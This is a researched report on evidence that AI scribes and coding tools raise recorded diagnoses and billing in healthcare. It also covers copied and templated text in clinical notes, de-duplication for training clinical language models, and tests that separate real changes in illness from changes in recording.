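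The most often quoted result comes from Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia. After its doctors began using a scribe from the company Abridge, billed physician work rose by 11% and risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit rose by 14%. These are Abridge's own numbers, which Dai and colleagues take from the company's blog. They also cite a white paper by Northwestern Medicine and Microsoft, which sells the scribe studied, that reports more high-level visits. Their other source is a 2024 study at the cancer practice Texas Oncology, where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

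The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, has less to gain from the answer. In January 2026 it brought together people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government. Its report on the meeting, *Administrative AI* (2026), concludes that providers' use of AI is raising the intensity of billing, and warns that this would push up costs "even if accurate". The share of office visits billed at high levels had already been growing for a decade, partly because patients were getting older.

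*PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) lists three figures from the institute's October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. Level 5 visits, the most complex kind, rose 5%, level 4 visits by established patients rose 7%, and billing rose by $1,004 per doctor per month. The billing figure comes from a single health system, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). It amounts to about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises, according to Wennberg and colleagues.

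These figures all show that billing goes up, but they count what doctors recorded, not what patients had. Dai and colleagues think the extra diagnoses often reflect details that busy doctors used to omit. That is plausible, but the change in recording is still a problem for the many models that use the number of recorded conditions as a measure of general ill health. If one clinic at Texas Oncology had a scribe and another did not, equally ill patients might have 4.1 diagnoses recorded at the first and 3.0 at the second, and the model would rate the first group as sicker. A developer needs to know the date each clinic, and ideally each doctor, started using the scribe.

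Insurers have begun to change the records in response. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. A dataset built from paid claims may therefore contain the level the insurer assigned, while one built from the hospital's system contains the doctor's, and neither level establishes how complicated the visit was.

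Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, said in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, though he expected savings later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

### Anaemia after childbirth

The most detailed case that AI is inflating hospital diagnoses comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 health insurers that together cover more than 100 million Americans. Its members pay hospital bills and would save money if hospitals, regulators or the public came to believe that recorded severity is too high, so they have as clear a stake in the answer as the hospitals do.

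Wennberg and colleagues, working with the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, studied claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They limited the analysis to billing groups with several grades of severity and called a stay complex if secondary diagnoses had moved it into a higher grade. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

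Maternity stays stood out, especially those coded for acute anaemia after heavy bleeding. To see whether more women were really bleeding heavily, the researchers looked at blood transfusions, a common treatment that is reliably recorded in claims. They divided hospitals by whether the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had grown by more than 30%.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
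|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growing hospitals, the code became three times as common while transfusions rose by 0.4 percentage points. Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rate flat, which is a little generous to their argument, since the rate rose by half. Still, there was one stay with a transfusion for every five with the code in 2022 and only one for every ten by 2025, a change that an increase in severe bleeding would not produce.

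One Blue Cross insurer also checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen unusually fast, from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The insurer's reviewers, who included an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the coded cases they audited met established clinical criteria. That is a misreporting rate above 80%, in the terms Zapzalka and colleagues use.

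If those charts were typical of the hospital system, true cases with the code made up at most 4.7% of its maternity stays in 2024 (a fifth of 23.5%). That is more than the 2.9% of stays that had the code at all in 2022. So a little of the rise could come from recording more of the true cases, although most of it would be false diagnoses. But the reviewers worked for the insurer, the hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the published account doesn't give the number of charts or the exact criteria.

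The anaemia code alone added an estimated $22 million to the insurers' costs. Spending on hospital stays rose by about 9% per member between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding. They calculated this share by estimating what the later stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple cases had remained the same as in 2022–2023. This method excludes the effect of higher prices, but if patients were actually sicker, it counts that increase in complexity as coding too.

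### The $942 million estimate

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's later *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives larger figures: $663 million for inpatient care that "may be tied" to AI coding tools, and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care that may be linked to more aggressive coding.

A second analysis, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, September 2026), covered hospital stays up to the end of 2025. It estimates that more intensive coding added $942 million to the insurers' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% and codes for too much acid in the body by 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. Treatment did not increase to match. As in the maternity wards, diagnoses of anaemia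 increased but transfusions did not.

The association argues that many of these secondary diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find. A human coder has limited time to search for one slightly abnormal result among hundreds, but a program can check them all. The result is usually correct, but it may not have amounted to an illness that mattered to the patient's care.

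The evidence that AI was responsible is weaker than the evidence that coding changed. The association's analysts looked at hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had publicly announced the use of AI. At one of them, a measure of complexity rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. The analysts then searched nationwide for hospitals with the same pattern. This search can't show that AI causes the pattern, because they used the pattern to guess which hospitals were using AI. Digital Health Insights notes that the March research doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals had, if any.

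### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals that receive these payments, published its main reply in August 2026, before the second analysis. It argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and chronic disease is becoming more common. Simpler cases have also moved to outpatient clinics. If a hospital used to admit 50 complicated patients and 50 simple ones, and 20 of the simple ones now go home the same day, the complicated share rises from 50% to 63% even if the hospital records diagnoses the same way as before.

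The association also points to changes in coding guidelines, which have led doctors to enter more specific diagnoses, and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. It says AI makes records more accurate and people still check the codes. The software companies agree. They told LaPointe (2026) that their tools correct years of under-documentation (*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

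Wennberg and colleagues' figures support this argument more than the insurers acknowledge. The fast-growing hospitals initially recorded the anaemia code on 4.0% of maternity stays, about half the rate elsewhere, although their transfusion rate was only slightly lower, as one would expect if they had been missing real cases. Catching up with the other hospitals' final rate of 8.2% would explain 4.2 of the 8.3 percentage points by which they rose, but not the rest of the rise to 12.3%, unless the other hospitals were missing cases too.

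The hospitals are also right that nobody has proved AI is the cause. Coded severity was rising before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite research that found more severe coding without sicker patients between 2012 and 2016, and a government review that found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Luke Chalker, who leads data science at the insurers' association, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). His colleague Razia Hashmi conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding", though she thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

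Finally, the hospitals accuse the insurers of inconsistency. Insurers describe their members as sick when Medicare pays them more for sicker members, but they suspect exaggeration when a hospital bills for the same kind of patient, and some lower the payment automatically without reading the notes. This criticism of the insurers' motives is fair, and MedPAC's estimates support it, but it doesn't help establish whether the women in the maternity wards had anaemia.

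Other parts of the reply are weaker. The American Hospital Association's evidence that patients are sicker is a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how complicated a hospital's patients are. Upcoding would also raise that index, because it depends on diagnosis codes. Ageing and the move to outpatient care also do little to explain the maternity figures, because women giving birth are not elderly and nearly all still go to hospital. In March 2026, the American Hospital Association (2026) itself advised Medicare that vendors should test AI coding tools for hallucinations, or details the software made up.

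### What the figures can decide

The anaemia dispute comes down to the three explanations for a rising rate. Each would leave a different combination of evidence.

| If the codes rose because of | Transfusions | Independent check of the charts |
|---|---|---|
| More women bleeding heavily | Rise with the codes | Confirms the new cases |
| Fuller recording of mild anaemia | Stay flat | Confirms the new cases |
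| Misreporting | Stay flat | Rejects the new cases |

Flat transfusion rates make the first explanation unlikely. They can't distinguish between the other two, because doctors treat most mild anaemia after childbirth with iron or wait for it to pass. A hospital that began weighing lost blood instead of estimating it by eye would find more true cases, and hardly any of those women would need a transfusion. The insurers' central comparison is therefore good evidence that the recording changed, but it gives little reason to think the new records are false.

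The chart audit is the only evidence here that directly tests whether recorded diagnoses were false. It strongly suggests misreporting at one hospital system but can't show how common misreporting is at the others. To estimate that, doctors with no stake in the bills would have to agree on what counts as a case, then review a random sample of charts from both groups of hospitals. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter". Whether such diagnoses are false depends on the definition used. If "anaemia" means only haemoglobin below a certain level, the diagnosis is correct even when nobody had to treat it.

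Even a perfect audit would not show whether AI caused the change in recorded diagnoses. Researchers would also need to know when each hospital turned on each tool, and any new targets, staff or coding rules that arrived at the same time. Hospitals and vendors have those dates, but the insurers' claims data do not include them.

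## Copied, templated and defensive text in clinical notes

An auditor who doubts a diagnosis code looks for support in the doctor's notes, and hospitals increasingly run language models on those notes directly. But doctors paste much of a modern hospital note from earlier notes or insert it from a *template*, a ready-made text in which the software fills in details such as test results. A sentence in today's note may describe the patient's condition last week, or the usual condition of patients in general. Doctors may also write with an insurer or a lawyer in mind.

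### Three reasons for the same sentence

Suppose "lungs clear on both sides" appears in a patient's notes five days running. The doctor may have pasted it to save time, to show enough of an examination to justify the bill, or to have proof in case of a lawsuit that somebody listened to the lungs. Only the last two motives make it strategic recording, because a doctor would paste to save time even if nobody used the notes to pay or judge doctors.

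Lack of time plays a part. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied residents (doctors in training) in an Oregon intensive care unit. On days when residents had more notes to write than usual, their notes were longer and contained more template text. The copied share also rose, but the correlation was only 0.07, so workload explains little of the copying. The software may explain more, because it requires a separate note for each visit or day. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, argue that pasting is a rational way to keep old but important facts where colleagues will see them.

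Billing rules can also fill a note with routine text. Until 2023, American emergency doctors had to document set elements of the history and physical examination to bill for a visit. According to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, the old standards encouraged copying and box-ticking, while the new ones require only what the doctor considers medically relevant. Payment can affect a note's tone too. In *Psychiatrists' perceptions of conditions and consequences*, a German psychiatrist said that senior doctors encourage staff to make patients "look much worse" on paper so that insurers won't refuse to pay. This single account shows that the motive exists but not how common it is.

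Readers can't tell the motive from the wording alone, and a single paste can serve all three purposes. Dates are better evidence. If routine examination text disappears from a hospital's emergency notes after January 2023, the new billing rules are a likely reason. The motive also affects the direction of the error. Text written for a bill or a lawyer tends to overstate the patient's illness or the thoroughness of care, but text pasted to save time describes an earlier condition, so it makes a recovering patient look too ill and a worsening patient look too well.

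### How much of the text is copied

Steinkamp and colleagues examined all 104 million notes on nearly two million adult patients at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's group of hospitals and clinics, from 2015 to 2020. Their program moved a ten-word window along each note, one word at a time. If the same ten words had already appeared in that patient's notes, it marked all ten as duplicates. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. A little over half of the duplicated text came from earlier notes by the same author, and the rest came from other people's notes.

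The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of that rise may be artificial. A note from early 2015 had few earlier notes in the dataset to match, and the hospitals changed their inpatient software during the period. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) also found an increase. Outpatient notes at one academic medical centre became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018, and their repeated share grew by 11 percentage points.

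Comparing notes can't show whether matching text was pasted or came from a shared template. Grattan and colleagues instead used the logs of Epic's software, which classifies every character in a note by its source. They grouped Epic's 12 categories into copied, templated and direct (typed or dictated) text. Across 60,127 notes by residents and senior doctors, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while direct text fell from 18% to 9%. The copied share of senior doctors' much shorter notes did not change.

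The researchers also checked the copied text for errors. One reviewer took a random sample of 180 notes written by residents in 2022 and compared the copied passages with drug records, scan reports and signed orders from the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the 173 usable notes (86%). Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% contradicted the evidence, for example by describing a drug as on hold when the patient was still getting it. The remaining 11% had once been true but were out of date.

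The 86% figure doesn't show that copying caused the errors. The reviewer looked only at copied text, so the study has no error rate for typed text as a comparison, and a doctor can leave out an antibiotic in any kind of note. Among the types of error, only out-of-date statements became more common as the copied share rose. No second reviewer checked the first one's judgments.

*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) reports milder findings. At two Seattle hospitals, notes had a median similarity of 66% to the previous day's note on the same patient. Doctors who reviewed pairs of notes thought copying posed some risk in about one pair in five, and that the risk was mostly minimal and never major. One doctor had copied "will obtain MRI" into a note that already contained the results of the scan. Payne and colleagues counted risks to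 patients, while Grattan and colleagues counted any disagreement with the evidence. Grattan's count is more relevant to a developer, because a model can learn from a false statement even if it endangered no one.

### What defensive charting adds and leaves out

*Defensive charting* means writing notes to protect the writer from blame, complaints or lawsuits. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a 2024 review of qualitative studies, found that clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other defensive change, including changes to treatment. They felt they had to record and justify every decision. One said, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself." They wrote more partly because they feared lawsuits and partly because managers' targets required more paperwork.

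Interviews like these show what clinicians believe they do, but they can't show how many sentences in a hospital's notes are defensive or whether those sentences are less accurate than others.

Patients' online access to their notes is easier to study, because it starts on a known date and gives clinicians a new reader who may complain. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of what happened after patients gained access. Between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid. They left out hunches that might have helped the next doctor and tentative diagnoses, especially of serious illnesses. Some wrote more vaguely about sensitive matters such as domestic violence, and some kept private "shadow records".

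Some of these omissions protect the patient rather than the clinician. *A Qualitative Analysis of How Online Access to Mental Health Notes* describes a clinician who wondered whether to record a patient's 40 years of methamphetamine use, because the patient's wife didn't know about it and might see the notes. Leaving it out to protect him wouldn't be strategic recording, but the fact would still be missing from the dataset.

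Surveys taken before patients can read their records probably exaggerate how much less candid doctors become. *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* cites an American survey of 116 primary care doctors in which 67% expected to be less candid, but only 49% reported being less candid a year after access began.

Only eight of the 42 studies in the review analysed the notes themselves, and their results conflict. Two found that notes became longer, while another found a long-term decline in length. Two found that notes became harder to read, and one found that they became easier. In one study of cancer care, the phrase "concerning for" became less common and "improving" more common, as one would expect if doctors were leaving out their suspicions. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate this effect from anything else that changed at the time. The evidence that clinicians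 feel pressure to write differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how their notes have changed.

If the clinicians' accounts are right, fear of lawsuits leads them to add justifications to a note, and patients' access leads them to leave out suspicions, so the note can become both longer and less informative.

### How copied text misleads a model

*Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) reports some of the first experiments on this problem, using notes on kidney patients at a New York hospital. Two notes on the same patient overlapped by 29% on average, compared with 2.9% for notes on different patients, even though all the patients had kidney disease.

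The researchers first ran a program that looks for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. It can find medical shorthand like "hip rplc" for a hip replacement. When they ran it on all 8,557 notes, 36% of the word pairs it found came from three patients or fewer. When they ran it on only each patient's latest note, the figure was about 1%. Some of the false discoveries were names. If a nurse's signature appears in one note and doctors copy that note five times, the program labels the nurse's surname and job title as a medical phrase.

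A test on newspaper articles showed that copying distorts results when it is uneven. Duplicating every article the same number of times left the program's results unchanged, but repeating some of the text once and some up to five times raised the number of word pairs in those results from about 2,500 to about 17,000. Copying in hospitals is uneven too. Steinkamp and colleagues found that patients with more notes had a higher share of duplicated text, so a model that counts words gives extra weight to whatever happened to those patients.

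Cohen and colleagues also tried a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. The full collection had almost seven times as many notes as the collection of latest notes, but the model trained on it was no better at predicting unseen text. Removing only the near-duplicates left 3,970 notes, and these gave better results than either collection.

Copying also makes old statements look current. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) cites a case in which an admission note planned heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors copied the plan for four days, but nobody ordered the drug. The patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lung. The notes would give a model four days of matching statements that the patient was to have heparin, although the record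 of drugs given would show none.

Missing statements are a less obvious problem. Where staff record only what is abnormal, a model can infer that a patient had no chest pain if the note doesn't mention any. If a template enters "no chest pain" for everyone until someone changes it, the statement gives the model very little information. And if doctors stop writing down suspected cancers because patients read the notes, a model can no longer infer that nobody was worried about cancer when a note doesn't mention it.

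### Tests on current language models

Cohen and colleagues' programs counted words, whereas a large language model can recognise that two passages repeat each other. Recent tests suggest that ordinary copying harms these models less. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built TRACE, a program that removes copied and templated text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, to extract facts from the original notes and from the shortened ones. On the shortened notes, the average F-measure was 0.004 higher for liver transplant patients and 0.009 lower for women giving birth, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

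In a random sample of 1,000 patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per patient. On this evidence, copying mostly costs money and takes up room in the model's input. But many of the facts tested were lasting ones, such as whether a patient had another chronic disease. Old and new notes usually agree about those, so the test provides little evidence about statements that go out of date.

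Language models can mishandle outdated statements outside medicine too. *STALE* (2026) tested them on 400 scenarios in which later information made an earlier memory invalid. Models often accepted questions that assumed the outdated fact was still true, and even when they recognised that a fact was outdated, they didn't always use the new one.

AI-written text in patient records may make AI summaries worse than copied human text does. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took the records of 300 hospital stays from before language models existed and added text that made up as much as half of the final record. Seven models then summarized each stay. Copied human text made little difference, but adding AI-written summaries of the earlier notes made all seven models' results slightly worse. When the added text was half of the record, the main model's accuracy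 rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. Copied notes reworded by an AI had no effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 25% of its summaries when the diagnosis was related to the patient's illness and in 16% when it wasn't, nearly always as a possibility. Standard quality scores didn't reveal the problem. These rates are rough, because a clinician who checked 24 cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Even so, a doctor who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" in such a summary may order a scan for a condition that nobody suspected.

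### Measuring and removing copies

De-duplication means removing repeated text so that each statement counts once. Two short invented notes on the same patient show how it works.

Monday: "Fever and cough since Friday. Crackles at the right lung base. Will order a chest X-ray today. Give oral antibiotics."

Tuesday: "Feels better. Fever and cough since Friday. Crackles at the right lung base. Will order a chest X-ray today. X-ray shows pneumonia. Give intravenous antibiotics."

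The first step is to measure the overlap. Tuesday's note has 25 words, counting "X-ray" as one. A search with a ten-word window finds 17 consecutive words, from "Fever" to "today", that also appear in Monday's note, so 68% of Tuesday's note is duplicated.

Next, the developer compares this figure with the software's logs. Suppose the doctor pasted all of Monday's note and then changed "oral" to "intravenous". In the log, "Give" and "antibiotics" would also count as copied, raising the share to 19 out of 25, or 76%. The window missed them because the edit interrupted the run. A large gap between the two measures is a reason to look at some notes by hand.

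The logs in Epic's reporting database list the earlier notes and templates that went into a note, but Cahoon and colleagues found that they don't mark the exact passages. TRACE therefore compares each listed source with the finished note and ignores matches shorter than 50 characters. It then searches for repeated text that the logs don't explain. Of the characters that TRACE flagged, 45% were found through the logs alone, 22% through the search alone and 33% through both, so a developer who has the logs should use both methods.

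The third step is to keep the first occurrence of each passage with its original date, and to record when it was repeated.

| Passage in Tuesday's note | Date first written | What the dataset keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Feels better | Tuesday | The text, dated Tuesday |
| Fever and cough since Friday | Monday | Monday's text, marked "repeated Tuesday" |
| Crackles at the right lung base | Monday | Monday's text, marked "repeated Tuesday" |
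| Will order a chest X-ray today | Monday | Monday's text, marked "repeated Tuesday" |
| X-ray shows pneumonia | Tuesday | The text, dated Tuesday |
| Give intravenous antibiotics | Tuesday | The text, dated Tuesday |

The plan to order an X-ray is now dated Monday, when it was still current, and no longer appears beside that X-ray's result.

Finally, all of a patient's notes must go into either the training set or the evaluation set. If a developer assigned notes at random, a patient's Monday note could end up in training and the Tuesday note in evaluation. The model would have been trained on two-thirds of the Tuesday note's text, and could score well by using what it had memorized about the patient. Splitting by patient prevents this even where de-duplication has missed copies. It doesn't deal with templates, because the same template can appear in different patients' notes on both sides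 of the split.

### What de-duplication wrongly removes

The doctor may have listened to the patient's lungs again on Tuesday and heard the same crackles, in which case the repeated sentence is a new observation in the same words. Without the "repeated Tuesday" mark, a patient whose crackles lasted five days would look the same as one whose crackles disappeared overnight. The mark doesn't show whether anyone examined the patient again, but it lets a reader consider that possibility.

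A less strict matching method could do more harm. If it treated sentences that differ by one word as duplicates, it would delete "Give intravenous antibiotics", which may be the most important change in the patient's treatment.

Templated text carries a similar risk because TRACE deletes all of it instead of keeping the first copy. When the logs don't show that a passage came from a template, TRACE treats any long passage that appears in the notes of more than five patients as templated. Cahoon and colleagues warn that this can remove real examination findings that doctors entered by ticking boxes. Two doctors who reviewed samples of the removed text judged that 0.3% to 6.6% of the characters were the note writer's own words, but they couldn't tell where another 7% to 16% came from. The researchers did not test how accurately TRACE identifies copied text, because no reliable answer key exists.

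Keeping only the first occurrence of copied text can also cause a model to miss a fact if the model reads only the most recent part of a long record. If a doctor recorded a penicillin allergy in 2019 and colleagues copied it into every later note, de-duplication would keep only the 2019 entry, and a model given only notes from 2024 onward would miss the allergy. The model's input should therefore include a separate list of lasting facts such as allergies, each with its date.

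Another option is to separate the old text from the new without deleting either. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that recommends ventilator settings. Each note is split into sentences that appeared in recent notes and sentences that didn't, and the model receives the two sets as separate inputs. The model's estimated results were better than with unsplit notes. Those estimates come from past hospital records, so no patient has yet been treated on the model's advice.

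### What AI scribes change

AI scribes make copying harder to measure. A scribe may repeat an old fact in new words, which a ten-word window won't detect. The measured overlap could then fall even if the notes contain no more new information. The logs can help because Epic also counts the characters a scribe produced.

Early studies found that digital scribes made notes longer. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 review, reports increases of 30 to 50 words per note in some cases and 542 characters in others. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where 100 senior doctors could decide for each patient whether to use a scribe. They used one in 18.2% of visits, and those notes were 690 characters shorter than notes written without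 one, after adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and parts of the department.

Before that adjustment, the average difference was 1,645 characters, so more than half of it came from who the patients were and who treated them. Doctors tended to use the scribe for younger and less seriously ill patients, and 30% of the scribe visits were by video, compared with 10% of the others. Some of the remaining 690 characters may have similar causes that the researchers couldn't measure. The notes written without a scribe were also long, with a median of almost 8,900 characters, so there may have been more to cut than in other clinics.

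Longer notes don't necessarily contain more information. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a 2026 before-and-after study, found that scribes' notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptom variables. The scribe could record only what was said aloud, and doctors often didn't describe the physical examination in enough detail. Doctors added some findings by hand, but the final notes were still less complete. In a dataset from such a clinic, a finding may be missing only because nobody said it aloud.

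When doctors edit these drafts, they seem to add much more than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of 248 notes, the scribe wrote 44,589 words. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, about 5% of the scribe's words. Either nearly all of the draft text was right or the doctors didn't check it closely, and we could only tell which by comparing the drafts with recordings of the visits.

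Doctors have a legal reason to check AI-drafted notes. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the doctor who signs such a note is liable for its errors in nearly every scenario, while vendors' contracts usually limit the vendor's liability. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) found no public malpractice cases tied to scribes as of September 2026, though there could be cases that aren't public. Patients in California have sued three health systems, but over recording visits without consent.

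Liability could make doctors read drafts more carefully, or it could encourage them to keep any sentence that makes the visit look thorough. So far there is little sign that it ensures careful reading. One evaluation that Shryock cites found omissions in 18% of notes that doctors had reviewed and invented details in 11.5%, although 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that anyone who has seen 49 perfect drafts will read the fiftieth carefully. His hospital has no technical way to check that doctors read notes before signing them. A developer who treats a signature as proof that a doctor confirmed every statement in a note will therefore trust some statements that nobody read.

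## Testing whether the patients changed or only the records

A doctor's note is weak evidence for a diagnosis code if the same people wrote both for the same reasons. When a recorded rate rises, a developer has to look elsewhere to find out whether patients became sicker, staff recorded more of the illness that was already there, or staff recorded illness that patients didn't have. The table lists five tests that can help, from the easiest to the most demanding.

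| Test | What it needs | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at the date of the incentive | Records from before and after | Slow changes, such as ageing | Anything else that began then |
| Bunching at a threshold | A number with a cut-off that affects payment | Sicker patients and fuller recording | Distortion far from the cut-off |
| Comparison group | Similar writers without the incentive | Changes that affect everyone | Other differences between the groups |
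| Codes that earn nothing | A list of unpaid codes for each year | Sicker patients or more thorough recording in general | A search for real cases of paid conditions only |
| Downstream variable | Something the illness causes, such as death | New cases as severe as the old ones | Real but milder cases |

### A jump on the right date

The health of a large population usually changes slowly, while a payment rule starts on a single day. Suppose the share of patients with a code has grown by 0.2 percentage points a quarter for three years, then grows by 3 points in the quarter when coders learn that the code pays. Ageing can't explain that jump. The developer should also run the test on quarters in which no rule changed, because if 3-point jumps turn up there too, this one is only weak evidence that the records changed and the patients didn't.

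The test can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effects of other changes in the same period, such as the longer claim form introduced shortly before Medicare's readmission penalties. It also can't distinguish false diagnoses from true ones that previously went unrecorded.

### Bunching at a threshold

Bunching just below a payment threshold is more specific evidence that records were altered. Since 2003, German hospitals' payment for treating a newborn has depended partly on birth weight, changing sharply at eight thresholds. Suppose one threshold is 1,500 grams, and ten babies weigh 1,490 grams and ten weigh 1,510. If staff record six of the heavier babies as 1,490, the records show 16 babies just below the threshold and four just above. A change in the babies' health would not produce a gap at exactly 1,500 grams. Neither would fuller recording, assuming staff already recorded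 every baby's weight.

*What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) uses German birth statistics from 1996 to 2010, including seven years before the new payments began. Those early years provide a baseline, because people tend to round weights, which can also make some values too common. An earlier version of the study, *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* (2013), estimates that hospitals moved at least 12,000 premature babies into lower weight classes and gained more than €100 million.

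In the example, each false weight is wrong by only 20 grams. That error would barely affect a model that uses the weight itself, but a model that uses the payment category would put six of the 20 babies in the wrong category.

Most diagnosis codes are either present or absent, so they have no threshold at which to look for bunching. The bunching test also misses cruder distortion away from the threshold. For example, the 45,000 Colombian families who all scored 31 were well below the cut-off of 47.

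### A comparison group without the incentive

An epidemic or a new coding standard affects every hospital, so a developer can allow for it by comparing writers who have the incentive with writers who don't. If a code rises from 10% to 15% of patients where it pays, and from 10% to 12% where it doesn't, the estimated effect of the incentive is the extra 3 percentage points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is easier to believe if they did in earlier years.

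Medicare's policymakers often use a version called the Demographic Estimate of Coding Intensity for private insurers. It divides the average risk score in private plans by the average in traditional Medicare, then divides the result by the same ratio calculated only from demographic facts, such as age. If members of private plans score 10% higher than people in traditional Medicare, but their demographics predict a score 2% lower, the estimate is 1.10 / 0.98, or about 1.12. All of that 12% counts as coding, although some of it may come from real differences in health or from illnesses missing from traditional Medicare's records.

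*Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* describes a method for estimating how many cases are missing from the comparison group's records. Some conditions should be recorded every year. If 100 people in traditional Medicare have a code for such a condition one year and only 85 of them have it the next, about 15% of cases are missing from the second year's records. The method raises the comparison group's figures to correct for this.

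The same paper measures both how many codes appear and how early in the year they appear. Suppose 10% of members in each of two programmes receive a new diagnosis, at the end of March in the first programme and at the end of September in the second. A count at the end of December shows no difference. But the diagnosed members have had the code for nine months in the first programme and three in the second, which averages 0.9 and 0.3 months across all members. A regulator that measured timing could therefore notice a new coding habit sooner. The paper also compares the most and least severe codes for a condition, since an insurer that turns mild dementia into severe dementia doesn't change the total number of diagnoses. In simulations, missing diagnoses affected these estimates less than they affected a measure similar to Medicare's. The researchers used simulated data because no real dataset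 available to them labels which codes are false.

Differences in the amount of care, as well as in payment, can lead groups to record different amounts of illness. Wennberg (2013) describes Medicare patients who moved to regions where doctors provide more care. These patients had more visits, tests and scans, and accumulated more recorded conditions. A comparison group therefore needs to have had about as many opportunities for diagnosis as the group under suspicion.

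### Codes that earn nothing

Diagnoses that don't affect payment can serve as a comparison within a single hospital or insurer. If patients are sicker, or a new AI scribe records every complaint, codes for these diagnoses should rise along with the codes that do affect payment. If only the codes that affect payment rise, money is the likely reason.

The developer needs the right list for each year because payment formulas change. Zapzalka and colleagues excluded codes that were unpaid in the year they studied but would count towards payment the next year, because insurers might already have had a reason to add them.

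This test shows whether payment influences recording, but not whether the extra codes are false. Some of those codes will be real cases, found because chart reviews look for conditions that bring payment and nobody looks for the others.

### Sepsis in bills and in clinical data

The other approach is to look for effects of the illness itself. A *downstream variable* is something that the patient's true state causes and the record does not. Kidney failure is one example, because sepsis can cause it, while a false code for sepsis only changes the bill.

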